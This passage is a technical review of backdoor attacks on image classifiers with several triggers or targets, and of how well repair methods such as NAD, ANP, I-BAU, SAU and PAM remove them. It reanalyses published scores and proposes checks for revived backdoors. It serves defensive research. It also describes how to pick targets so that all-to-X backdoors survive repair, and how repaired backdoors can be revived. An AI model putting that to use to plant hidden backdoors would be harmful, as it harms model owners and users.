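| Dataset | Triggers per target | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after NAD | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 99.10% | 99.81% | 11.35% | 19.87% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.27% | 98.51% | 11.35% | 20.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.32% | 99.72% | 40.78% | 10.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.87% | 99.81% | 36.88% | 7.66% |
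| GTSRB | 1 | 99.22% | 99.64% | 7.11% | 0.18% |
| GTSRB | 10 | 99.35% | 99.89% | 8.31% | 1.26% |

The digit models almost certainly predict the same class for every image. The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,135 are 1s, so a model that always predicts "1" has an accuracy of exactly 11.35%. The ASR fits as well. If 1 is among the five targets, such a model predicts the attacker's intended class for about 20% of triggered images.

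ANP, the pruning method, also produced exactly the same accuracy (11.35%) and ASR (20.32%) as NAD on the model with ten triggers per target. Two such different repairs are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place unless each left a model that predicts the same class for every image. This is an inference from the scores, but the 20% ASR shouldn't be read as a backdoor that survived in one image out of five.

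If the test leaves out target-class images, a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor should have an ASR of about 6.6% at 40.78% accuracy and about 7.0% at 36.88% accuracy. The measured rates were 10.88% and 7.66%, so NAD seems to have removed most of the backdoors, along with more than half of the model's accuracy.

Hou and colleagues conclude that their attack resists NAD, on the grounds that accuracy fell even more than ASR. In their figures, that is true only for the digits. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger per target, for instance, ASR fell by 89 points and accuracy by 53. NAD destroyed the attack there, but it also destroyed the model, so the result is no use to the defender. They also report similar resistance with other numbers of triggers and targets, so it's doubtful that having five targets caused the collapse. NAD's settings are at least as likely a cause.

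The hidden pictures used as triggers are themselves clean pictures of the target class, which could cause a separate problem for methods such as BCU that these tests can't reveal. A teacher's response to the trigger may overlap with its normal response to trucks, which the student needs to learn.

Other defences failed in simpler ways. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below its threshold of 2, so a defender relying on it would not have started the repair. ANP kept accuracy at about 93% on CIFAR-10 but left the attack success rate at around 90%.

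### Ten triggers under three kinds of label

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, revised in 2025, has the most informative of the three experiments because Li and colleagues changed only the triggers' targets. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with ten triggers, each on its own 500 images. The triggers were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, SIG, WaNet, a smooth trigger, the Dynamic trigger, a single altered pixel, a photo filter called Nashville, and an adversarially altered version of the BadNets checkerboard.

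They trained models with three kinds of label:

- **Shared target.** All ten triggers lead to the same class.
- **Next class.** Every trigger sends each image to the class after its true one, as in an all-to-all attack.
- **Random targets.** There is no common target, and each class is equally likely to be chosen.

The definition of random targets doesn't make clear whether the attacker draws one target per trigger or a new one for every image. The results suggest one per trigger, since several triggers had an ASR of 100% and no network could predict a label drawn at random for each image. This version therefore matches the usual multi-target layout, in which each trigger has its own target, except that two triggers may share the same one.

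The defender had only 500 clean images. These are average ASRs over the ten triggers:

| Method | Shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% |
| NAD | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% |
| ANP | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% |

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) removed 69% of the original attack success rate when the triggers shared a target, but only 35% with next-class labels and 29% with random targets. It lowered clean accuracy from about 93% to between 85% and 87%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) was the best method in the table when the triggers shared a target, but it had almost no effect when the targets differed.

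Giving the triggers different targets made removal harder, but using ten triggers doesn't seem to have done so by itself. In the original NAD tests, a clean set of the same size left an average ASR of 35.93% against single triggers, slightly worse than the 30.79% here with ten triggers. One possible reason is that a repair can weaken ten triggers at once by making the model less likely to predict their shared target. With different targets, it would have to weaken each trigger's connection to its target separately.

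Separate targets also lower the ASR only modestly. When Li and colleagues cut the poisoning to 50 images per trigger, the average ASR over four networks was 82.93% with a shared target and 65.67% with random targets. It was only 38.43% with next-class labels, which are harder to learn.

NAD's effectiveness varied greatly by trigger. With random targets, the ASR after NAD was 99.11% for the Dynamic trigger, 91.54% for the photo filter, 86.28% for the smooth trigger and 34.32% for BadNets.

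Two of the triggers also seem to have interfered with each other. BadNets and its adversarially altered version look alike, and both had an ASR of 100% when they shared a target. With random targets, their rates before any repair were 55.68% and 39.41%, which add up to about 95%. The network probably failed to distinguish the two triggers and assigned images with either one to one target or the other. After ANP, the rates rose to 65.53% and 83.55%. A repair can evidently make a trigger more effective, perhaps by weakening another trigger, so a trigger with a low ASR before the repair is still worth testing afterwards.

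In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues combined "backdoor unlearning" with a second method, such as fine-tuning or ANP, and got an ASR of at most 3% with clean accuracy above 90%, which would be a large improvement on fine-tuning alone. But they report this in a single sentence, without breaking it down by trigger or saying which kind of label it covers. They describe the first stage as exposing the backdoor, so it may make the model forget its normal task so that the backdoor stands out, rather than unlearn the triggers directly. The result is a good reason to test such combinations properly, but a defender shouldn't rely on it yet.

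### Why the results disagree

These are the CIFAR-10 results for NAD from the three experiments, using one trigger per target for the hidden pictures and random targets for the ten triggers:

| | Zeng and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Clean images | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy lost | 8.6 points | 52.5 points | 6.0 points |
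| ASR after NAD | 10.93% | 10.88% | 62.88% |

Differences in trigger type explain only part of the gap between the two experiments. The ten-trigger set includes the Dynamic trigger and the photo filter, which were the hardest to remove and are absent from the seven-trigger set. But BadNets, Trojan, Blend and smooth triggers appear in both sets, and NAD left those four with an average ASR of about 11% in the seven-trigger test and 60% in the ten-trigger test.

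**The amount of clean data** probably matters more, since one defender had ten times as many images as the other. But it can't be the whole explanation, because NAD failed in opposite ways when it had little clean data. When Zeng and colleagues cut its clean set from 5,000 images to 500 in a single-target test with the Trojan watermark, accuracy fell from 56.84% to 38.5%, but the ASR stayed below 10%. In the ten-trigger test, NAD with 500 images kept its accuracy but did not remove the backdoors.

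**The poisoning rate** could help explain why the two tests gave different results. Each trigger was on 2.9% of the training images in the seven-trigger test and 1% in the ten-trigger test. In the single-target tests with the watermark, NAD also did less damage and removed less of the backdoor at lower poisoning rates.

Tuning could explain much of the remaining difference, because NAD is so sensitive to its settings. Hou and colleagues used NAD's published settings, while Li and colleagues tuned every defence for the best performance they could get. A heavier weight might have removed more of the ten backdoors but reduced accuracy further.

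None of the experiments changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The unlearning method I-BAU did well on GTSRB with 5,000 clean images and seven additive triggers, but it hasn't been tested on the ten-trigger set, where the defender has a tenth of the data and some triggers warp the image or depend on it.

### A guarantee for several targets

SAU has a theoretical argument for why it should work against several targets. Wei and colleagues extend their bound by letting $T(x)$ be the set of all trigger and target pairs that the attacker can use on an image $x$. Writing $g(x,\Delta)$ for the image with trigger $\Delta$ added, they define the backdoor risk as

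$$R_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{(\Delta,t)\in T(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(g(x_i,\Delta)) = t \neq y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the trigger works and 0 when it doesn't, so an image counts as vulnerable if at least one trigger works on it. This is stricter than the average ASR in the experiments above, and it is the right measure when an attacker needs only one trigger to work. Suppose seven triggers each work on 4% of images. The average is 4%, but the risk could be anything from 4%, if they all work on the same images, to 28%, if no two work on the same image.

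As before, this risk can't exceed $R_{\text{sub}}$, which can't exceed $R_{\text{adv}}$. The images that need a shared adversarial example to count towards $R_{\text{sub}}$ are now those on which every trigger worked in the original model.

The guarantee still requires every trigger to be within the limit on changes, so it doesn't apply if even one trigger is too large. Both the seven-trigger and ten-trigger sets include a BadNets patch, which can exceed SAU's usual limit.

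The bound also fits SAU's training less well as triggers are added. SAU looks only for shared adversarial examples, as if every trigger had worked on every clean image before the repair. In the ten-trigger model with random targets, one trigger had an ASR of 39.41%, so all ten can have worked on at most that share of the test images. This may matter little in practice, because any trigger that worked on an image before the repair and still works afterwards produces a shared example. But SAU could miss a trigger that failed on an image before the repair and works on it afterwards. ANP may have produced such cases when it strengthened the altered BadNets trigger.

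The main experiments by Wei and colleagues use a single target, so they support the method but not this extension of it.

### Finding the targets when most classes have one

Some attacks give every class its own trigger. Hou and colleagues describe one called Marksman, in which the attacker controls training and can make the model assign any image to any class. Because every class is a target, there are no untargeted classes to compare the targets with.

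The defence proposed by Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, avoids this problem by testing each class separately. It relies on a difference between triggers and ordinary adversarial changes. A change that turns one particular cat into a truck usually works only on that cat, while a trigger works on almost any image. The method has four steps:

1. Split the clean images into two sets.
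2. For each image in the first set and each wrong class, search for a small patch that makes the model choose that class. With ten classes, this means nine searches per image.
3. Paste each patch onto all the images in the second set and record the model's answers.
4. Flag the class if the answers are nearly all the same.

The measure for the last step is entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they are spread evenly. If a trigger works on a share $1-\delta$ of the images and there are $C$ classes, the entropy $H$ can't exceed

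$$H \le -(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}$$

To catch any trigger with an ASR of at least 90% on ten classes, the defender sets $\delta = 0.1$ and flags patches whose entropy is below a threshold of about 0.79. Answers spread evenly over ten classes have an entropy of 3.32. The threshold doesn't depend on the other classes, so the method can work even if all of them are targets.

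Harikumar and colleagues tested the method on models backdoored with small patches of random colours, one for each target, which the attacker could place anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, seven of the ten classes were targets and the attack had an ASR of 100%. They report better detection than existing methods. The method doesn't remove backdoors, but it produces a patch for each target it finds, and a defender could retrain the model on correctly labelled images containing those patches, as Neural Cleanse does. The method might still miss some triggers, as Neural Cleanse did when several triggers shared a target.

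The search also assumes that the trigger is a small patch, so it doesn't cover WaNet, Blend or the hidden pictures. A defender who can't reconstruct the triggers could leave the model as it is and screen its inputs instead. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, which also suppresses suspicious activity inside the network. Its tests cover all 255 combinations of eight triggers, whereas the removal experiments above test triggers one at a time and so don't show how a repaired model responds to an image carrying several. The filter leaves the backdoors in place, so it has to run for as long as the model is in use.

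Like Neural Cleanse, the method of Harikumar and colleagues works poorly when the target depends on the image's true class. The same patch turns cats into deer and trucks into airplanes, so the classifier's predictions are spread over all ten classes and their entropy is close to its maximum.

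## Evidence on one trigger with many targets

When one trigger has many targets, the network can't rely on a simple shortcut, because the target class depends on what the picture shows. To misclassify a cat as a deer as the attacker intends, the network has to detect the white square and recognise the cat.

Defences built for one target class rely on two side effects of a simple shortcut. One class becomes unusually easy to reach, and the network learns the poisoned images unusually fast. Both effects are weaker when the target depends on the image's true class.

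### Why Neural Cleanse and ABL stop working

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that sends almost every image to a given class. In a single-target attack, a copy of the white square is enough for the target class. In an all-to-all attack, the square sends only cats to "deer". The patch for "deer" must also work on other images, such as trucks and ships, and the backdoor doesn't help with those. The smallest patch that works is therefore large, as it would be in a model with no backdoor. The same is true of every other class.

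Even two targets can cause this failure. When each target had its own trigger, Neural Cleanse still worked on GTSRB with up to eight targets among 43 classes, because each target had a small patch that worked on every image. With one trigger and two targets, the square sends some classes to one target and the rest to the other, so its success rate for either target is far below the 99% the search requires.

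Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) studied "all-to-X" attacks, in which one trigger has X targets. They measured the reconstructed patches on CIFAR-10. When the attack had one target, that class's patch was much smaller than the other nine. With more targets, all ten patches were similar in size and Neural Cleanse found no outlier.

Searching the internal features instead of the pixels runs into a related problem. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* looks for one shift $\delta$ that, added to the features of any image, sends it to the target class. Suppose an all-to-all trigger also worked by adding one fixed shift. Let $w_y$ be the final layer's weights for class $y$, and let $g_y$ be the margin by which the model preferred the true class $y$ to the next class before the shift. The attack then needs

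$$(w_{y+1} - w_y)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; g_y \;>\; 0 \quad \text{for every class } y$$

If we add up these conditions for all the classes, the left side is zero, because the last class leads back to the first and each $w_y$ therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right side is positive, so no single shift can satisfy all the conditions, however large it is. The trigger has to move images of different classes in different directions, which a search for one shared direction can't capture. The method's standard experiments send all triggered images to one class, so they don't test this case.

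Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) instead assumes that the network learns poisoned images first, so it sets aside the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly early in training only when there was one target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean images. This makes sense, because the network can't learn to label a triggered cat "deer" until it can recognise cats. With ten targets, then, ABL is probably setting aside mostly clean images.

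### All-to-all results for NAD and I-BAU

Zeng and colleagues included an all-to-all attack in their 2021 comparison. They put the BadNets white square on 20% of the training images, relabelled each with the next class, and trained the same small VGG network as in their other tests. The defender had 5,000 clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
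| No defence | 85.02% | 86.38% | 95.42% | 97.10% |
| Neural Cleanse | 82.88% | 85.38% | – | – |
| TABOR | no trigger found | – | 47.07% | 98.63% |
| DeepInspect | 56.38% | 84.74% | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | 66.46% | 84.48% | 67.34% | 99.45% |
| NAD | 2.34% | 75.70% | 0.42% | 25.53% |
| I-BAU | 10.46% | 80.34% | 0.04% | 99.13% |

Neural Cleanse barely changed the attack success rate (ASR). DeepInspect and TABOR, which also reconstruct triggers, removed part of the backdoor when they found a candidate trigger to train on. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training on clean images, since fine-pruning also lowered the ASR without reconstructing a trigger.

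I-BAU searches for a pattern, shared across images, that raises the loss on the correct labels, so it doesn't need one class to stand out. An all-to-all trigger raises this loss for images of every class, but a single-target trigger doesn't raise it for images that already belong to the target class.

I-BAU seems to have removed the backdoor on GTSRB, where Zeng and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds. Its ASR of 0.04% is about three of the 7,630 test images. A model with the same accuracy and no backdoor would be expected to misclassify one or two images as the attacker's class. NAD's low ASR on GTSRB is weak evidence that it removed the backdoor, because the repaired model misclassified three-quarters of clean images.

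### Is 10.46% just chance?

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. If a model has no backdoor and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, its expected ASR is its error rate divided by nine:

- **NAD:** $(1 - 0.7570)/9 = 2.7\%$, compared with a measured 2.34%.
- **I-BAU:** $(1 - 0.8034)/9 = 2.2\%$, compared with a measured 10.46%.

NAD's result is what a model without a backdoor would produce, though the repair lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. I-BAU's ASR is nearly five times the rate expected without a backdoor. A model that is right 80% of the time isn't guessing at random, so the 10% that Zeng and colleagues treat as random guessing is the wrong baseline.

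The gap is too large to be sampling error. With 5,000 test images, I-BAU's score corresponds to 523 successful attacks, compared with an expected 109. Random variation would typically move the count only about ten away from the expected number.

Uneven errors could explain some of the gap. The model got 19.66% of clean images wrong, so its errors alone would produce an ASR of 10.46% only if more than half of them put the image in the next class in the list. A few of the attack's pairs are plausible mistakes, such as a bird classified as a cat or a ship as a truck. But the attack pairs cats with "deer" and dogs with "frog", so the common confusion between cats and dogs doesn't raise the ASR.

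The white square might also cause mistakes by itself. The calculation misses these because it uses accuracy on clean images, as Zeng and colleagues don't report robust accuracy. But if the errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, the model would have to misclassify 94% of triggered images to reach an ASR of 10.46%, so part of the backdoor most likely survived.

Even if some of the backdoor survived, I-BAU might have removed it with more training. Zeng and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy, as in their other CIFAR-10 tests, and I-BAU was still 4.6 points more accurate than NAD here, so they could have continued training.

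NAD's success on CIFAR-10 also looks less reliable when compared with other experiments that used smaller clean sets. NAD left an ASR of 11.6% in Pang and colleagues' all-to-all test and 53.54% in the ten-trigger experiment with next-class labels. The networks, poisoning rates and number of triggers also differ, so the amount of clean data may not be the main cause of the difference.

### Six defences against two to ten targets

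Wang and colleagues tested more defences and varied the number of targets. They put a 3×3 white square on 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, trained ResNet-18, and repeated each test five times. With ten targets, each class's target was the next class. With fewer, they assigned the targets at random.

Three of the six defences are Neural Cleanse, ABL and fine-pruning. The others are:

- **V&B** (short for "the Victim and the Beneficiary") uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one. Like ABL, it assumes that the network learns poisoned images first.
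- **SCALE-UP** multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. With a simple backdoor, it usually does.
- **IBD-PSC** makes a similar check but leaves the image alone. It amplifies the parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal activity.

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect triggered images. To turn them into repairs, the researchers used each to pick out 1% of the training images and then applied ABL's unlearning step to those images. The table gives the average ASR after each defence:

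| Targets | No defence | Neural Cleanse | ABL | V&B | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 5.8% |

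All six defences worked fairly well when the trigger had one target. With two or more targets, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 70% in 14 of the 24 tests and fell below 20% in only three. Neural Cleanse had no effect beyond normal variation between runs.

With two targets, ABL probably failed because it selected the wrong images. ABL and IBD-PSC each selected 500 images and used the same unlearning step, but the ASR was 86.0% after ABL and 5.9% after IBD-PSC. Unlearning can evidently remove a backdoor with class-dependent targets if the defender finds the right images.

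IBD-PSC became less reliable as the number of targets grew. With five targets, its ASR had a standard deviation of 35.6 points, so it must have worked much better in some runs than in others. Wang and colleagues found that the model's predictions on triggered images stayed stable under the amplification when there was one target, but changed quickly when there were more, as predictions on clean images do. A network that has to recognise the true class can't rely on the trigger alone, so disturbing the network also disturbs the backdoor.

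In a separate test of IBD-PSC with the same dataset, network and poisoning rate, Wang and colleagues gave each target its own trigger, using patches of different intensities. IBD-PSC held the ASR below 40% for two, five, eight and ten targets, but with one shared trigger it did so only for two. Most of the backdoor's resistance at ten targets therefore seems to come from class-dependence rather than the number of targets, although an ASR approaching 40% would still be a poor repair.

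### Where the explanations fall short

Fine-pruning doesn't fit the general pattern. It relies on the backdoor using neurons that are inactive on clean images. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails with several targets because the network must first recognise a triggered image's true class, which it does with the same neurons it uses for clean images. Their argument should apply most strongly with ten targets, where each class has a different target, but fine-pruning left an average ASR of only 5.8% in that case.

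A defender shouldn't count on that average. The standard deviation across runs was 10.1 points, which could mean, for example, that four runs ended near 1% and one near 25%. Fine-pruning also left a higher ASR in other tests. It left 23% to 45% with ten targets at lower poisoning rates of 0.2% to 0.6%, and 66.46% in Zeng and colleagues' all-to-all test.

Learning speed doesn't fully explain the results either, because V&B makes the same assumption about it as ABL but still worked against two targets. Wang and colleagues also lowered ABL's learning rate for unlearning, because the published rate did too much damage to a model trained without an attack. ABL still removed the single-target backdoor at the lower rate, but the change may have weakened the defence in harder cases.

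ABL did better when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With ten targets, the ASR after ABL was 2.3% at 0.2% poisoning, 10.3% at 0.4% and 44.1% at 0.6%. This is partly because the backdoor was weak to begin with at 0.2% poisoning, where its ASR was only 43.8% before any defence.

The study doesn't report clean accuracy after the defences, so it's unclear how many of the low scores came from damaged models. It also doesn't report robust accuracy. It doesn't test I-BAU or any method that distils from a teacher on clean images, such as NAD. Its results are strong evidence against relying on the six defences it tested, but they don't contradict I-BAU's success on GTSRB.

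### A better choice of targets

A low success rate used to be the attacker's main problem with this kind of backdoor. Wang and colleagues show that much of the difficulty comes from choosing targets carelessly. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and average its internal features over the images of each class. This gives every class $i$ a position $P_i$.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the classes into $X$ groups, so that similar classes end up together.
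3. Give each group $C_i$ a different target $G(C_i)$, as far as possible from the classes in the group.

The third step maximises the total distance between classes and their targets:

$$\max_G \sum_{i=1}^{X} \sum_{j \in C_i} \big\| P_j - P_{G(C_i)} \big\|_2$$

Grouping similar classes helps the network identify an image's group. Choosing distant targets keeps the backdoor from interfering with the ordinary boundaries between similar classes. With ten targets on CIFAR-10, each class forms its own group, so only the choice of distant targets matters. In one ten-target example, the trigger makes the network classify cats as ships, airplanes as dogs and trucks as birds.

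With five targets and 100 poisoned images (0.2% of CIFAR-10), this raised the ASR from 50.7% to 73.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of a clean model's 91.7%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, averaging 25.8 points with ten targets, because a random assignment is less likely to be good when there are more classes. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network, since planning the attack with a different network or training algorithm changed the ASR by less than 3.3 points.

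The better mapping also helped the attack survive repair. Wang and colleagues compared it with the simpler mappings under all six defences, at three poisoning rates and four target counts, and it had the higher ASR in 58 of the 72 comparisons. With ten targets and 0.6% poisoning, for example, the ASR after ABL was 61.7% instead of 44.1%.

Ordinary classifiers rarely mistake cats for ships, so under this mapping a model with no backdoor should have an even lower ASR than the formula for evenly spread errors predicts. An ASR of a few per cent after repair would therefore be stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than it would be with next-class targets.

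The attack still depends on the network recognising the original class, which limits the attacker's choice of trigger. Patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image. Wang and colleagues attribute this to blended patterns obscuring the features the network needs to identify the class.

### Newer unlearning methods

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests of BI-BAU on CIFAR-10 used only attacks with one target. The version of BI-BAU for a known target pushes every altered image towards the same class, so it would need changes to handle an all-to-all attack. The version for an unknown target is more promising, because it allows any wrong answer from the backdoored model, and that answer can differ for each image.

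Even so, BI-BAU may have difficulty removing an all-to-all backdoor without harming accuracy, because its theory treats the clean and backdoor tasks as nearly independent. In the single-target test that supports this, the ASR peaked within the first five epochs, well before the network had learned the clean task. An all-to-all backdoor can't develop that early because it needs the features that distinguish the classes, so the two tasks probably overlap. BI-BAU lost the most accuracy on attacks with this kind of overlap, such as SIG and Narcissus.

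The bound for Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) covers all-to-all attacks in principle, but the main SAU experiments don't include them. Wang and colleagues' ten-target mapping would be a demanding test for both methods, especially if the clean set were small and robust accuracy were reported alongside attack success rate.

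## Checking that the backdoor is gone and what its removal cost

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a repair worked, that it ruined the model, or that the backdoor is dormant and easy to revive. To tell these apart, a tester should first test every trigger and target, then check whether the backdoor returns, and finally measure how much accuracy the model lost in the repair.

Most of these checks require the real trigger, so they suit researchers who plant the backdoors themselves. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can plant known backdoors in a similar model and repair it with the same settings. This tests the method on that kind of model, but it can't prove that the owner's own model is clean.

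### Measure every trigger and target separately

Suppose that after a repair, the trigger of an all-to-all backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model still turns half of the cats into deer but works on only 2% of images from the other nine classes. The average ASR is 6.8%, which makes the repair look fairly good.

A table for each trigger, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, would show the problem. It also gives the robust accuracy and shows which classes the remaining errors fall into. On CIFAR-10, each row covers 1,000 test images, so an ASR near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, each row covers only 100 images and the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the figures for single classes are rough.

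Results also vary between training runs. *TARE* describes eleven WaNet models trained in BackdoorBench with different random seeds. Eight had an ASR of 94% to 99% before any repair. The other three had only 37%, 64% and 75%, although their clean accuracy looked normal. A researcher who trains one model and doesn't check its ASR first could credit a defence with removing a backdoor that never fully formed.

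Repair results also vary from model to model. Across fourteen BadNets models, NAD left an average ASR of 2.2%, but 13.8% on one of them. Fine-pruning that removed 20% of the channels left an average ASR of 6.2% and a maximum of 31.8%. The worst result is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

The choice of attack makes an even larger difference. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each lowered the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less on all eleven models. Against four other attacks, including Blend and Refool, only one of 69 repairs with these methods lowered the ASR that far.

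Published tests of backdoor defences are often too narrow. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. Few papers tried clean-label attacks, and almost none tested defences against an attacker who knew about them. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments on sixteen repair methods and found that performance varied considerably between settings. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

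A low ASR should count as a success only if the model still works. *TARE* requires clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its value before the repair. This limit is far too loose for a model in use, but it rules out collapsed models like those in the hidden-picture experiments. An early version of ANP in the *TARE* code produced models with 10% accuracy, which a threshold on ASR alone counted as successful repairs.

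### Test whether the backdoor comes back

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models repaired with five methods could regain their backdoors: I-BAU, ANP, BTI-DBF and two improved forms of fine-tuning. All five gave a low attack success rate (ASR) at first. After a brief round of further training designed to revive the backdoor, the ASR rose sharply for every method, and by more than 80 percentage points on average for ANP and one of the fine-tuning methods.

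Two comparisons suggest that the repairs left part of the backdoor behind. Models that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the training was too short to plant a new one. Models that the researchers had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels also kept a low ASR. On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, their average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

The test assumes that someone can retrain the model, which an outside attacker usually can't do. But an owner may unintentionally revive the backdoor by fine-tuning a repaired model on new data from an untrusted source. Min and colleagues also found a way to revive it without changing the weights, which raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points.

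Their explanation concerns how far a repair moves the model. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_b$, with those of the repaired one, $\theta_r$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_b + t\,\theta_r$$

One test mixes the weights of the backdoored model ($t=0$) and the repaired model ($t=1$) and measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the mixtures. For most repairs, ASR had passed 20% by the time the mixture was about half backdoored. For the models repaired with the real trigger, ASR was 2% or less at that point and remained low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as ASR is low, while the model is still close to its old weights.

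The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. The defender reconstructs triggers with BTI-DBF, adds them to clean images and keeps the correct labels. PAM then minimises the loss at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model than the current weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_{\theta+\rho d}(x),\,y\big)\big], \qquad d = \frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\|\theta_b-\theta\|_2}$$

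Here $\rho$ is how far the weights are shifted back towards the backdoored model. At each step, the defender computes the gradient at the shifted point and applies it to the current weights. If the backdoor starts to work again at the shifted point, the loss there is high and the update moves the model further from that point.

| Dataset (ResNet-18, 5% poisoning) | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, PAM | ASR, PAM | ASR after brief retraining |
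|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.83% | 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.10% | 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% |

The paper reports an average ASR below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its own Tiny ImageNet result contradicts this. On CIFAR-10, the researchers chose $\rho$ separately for different attacks. They suggest that a defender raise $\rho$ as far as possible while keeping clean accuracy acceptable, and report that results changed little above 0.3.

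In 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated both tests on ten attacks, including two designed to hide the difference between clean and triggered images inside the network. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RNP is another pruning method, and BI-BAU is the version for an unknown target.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining | ASR, revived without retraining |
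|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% | 44.84% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Training on the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

SAU initially had the second-lowest attack success rate of the methods that don't use the real trigger, but the highest after retraining, so ranking repairs by their initial rate would have been badly misleading.

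BI-BAU looks almost as good as training on the real trigger mostly because of one attack, Refool. After retraining, the models repaired with the real trigger had an ASR of 70.80% on Refool, compared with 11.60% for BI-BAU. Without Refool, the average is about 3.3% for the real trigger and 12.6% for BI-BAU. Backdoors in the models repaired by BI-BAU also came back more strongly for SIG (33.77%) and Narcissus (20.92%), the clean-label attacks on which it had already lost the most accuracy. On the classifier built from CLIP's image encoder, BI-BAU's average ASR rose from 5.40% to 19.30%, and its ASR on BadNets reached 54.98%. BI-BAU is a large improvement on the other methods, but it doesn't fully remove every backdoor.

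PAM did much worse here than in its original tests. For BadNets, its ASR after retraining was 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in 2024, although both studies used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues argue that PAM depends on how well BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger. That may explain the poor results on Refool and SIG, but the BadNets trigger is usually one of the easier ones to reconstruct. Differences in training or tuning are just as plausible an explanation. A defender should therefore repeat this test on their own set-up, and include a model that never had a backdoor to measure how much ASR the retraining alone produces.

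### Measure the cost on a model with no backdoor

Researchers usually report how much a repair lowers the backdoored model's clean accuracy. This drop combines the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor with the accuracy that any model would lose under the same procedure. Abad and colleagues found that papers seldom report what a defence does when there is no attack.

*TARE* (October 2026) measures the loss from removing a backdoor by comparing the model with a twin trained the same way but without the poison. The tester runs the same defence on both models and reports both losses. The name refers to the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of its contents.

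BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so its twins have ten poisoned images among 50,000, and *TARE* accepts a twin only if its ASR is below 5%. These are the average losses for BadNets on CIFAR-10, over up to eleven pairs of models:

| Defence | Accuracy lost, backdoored model | Accuracy lost, twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
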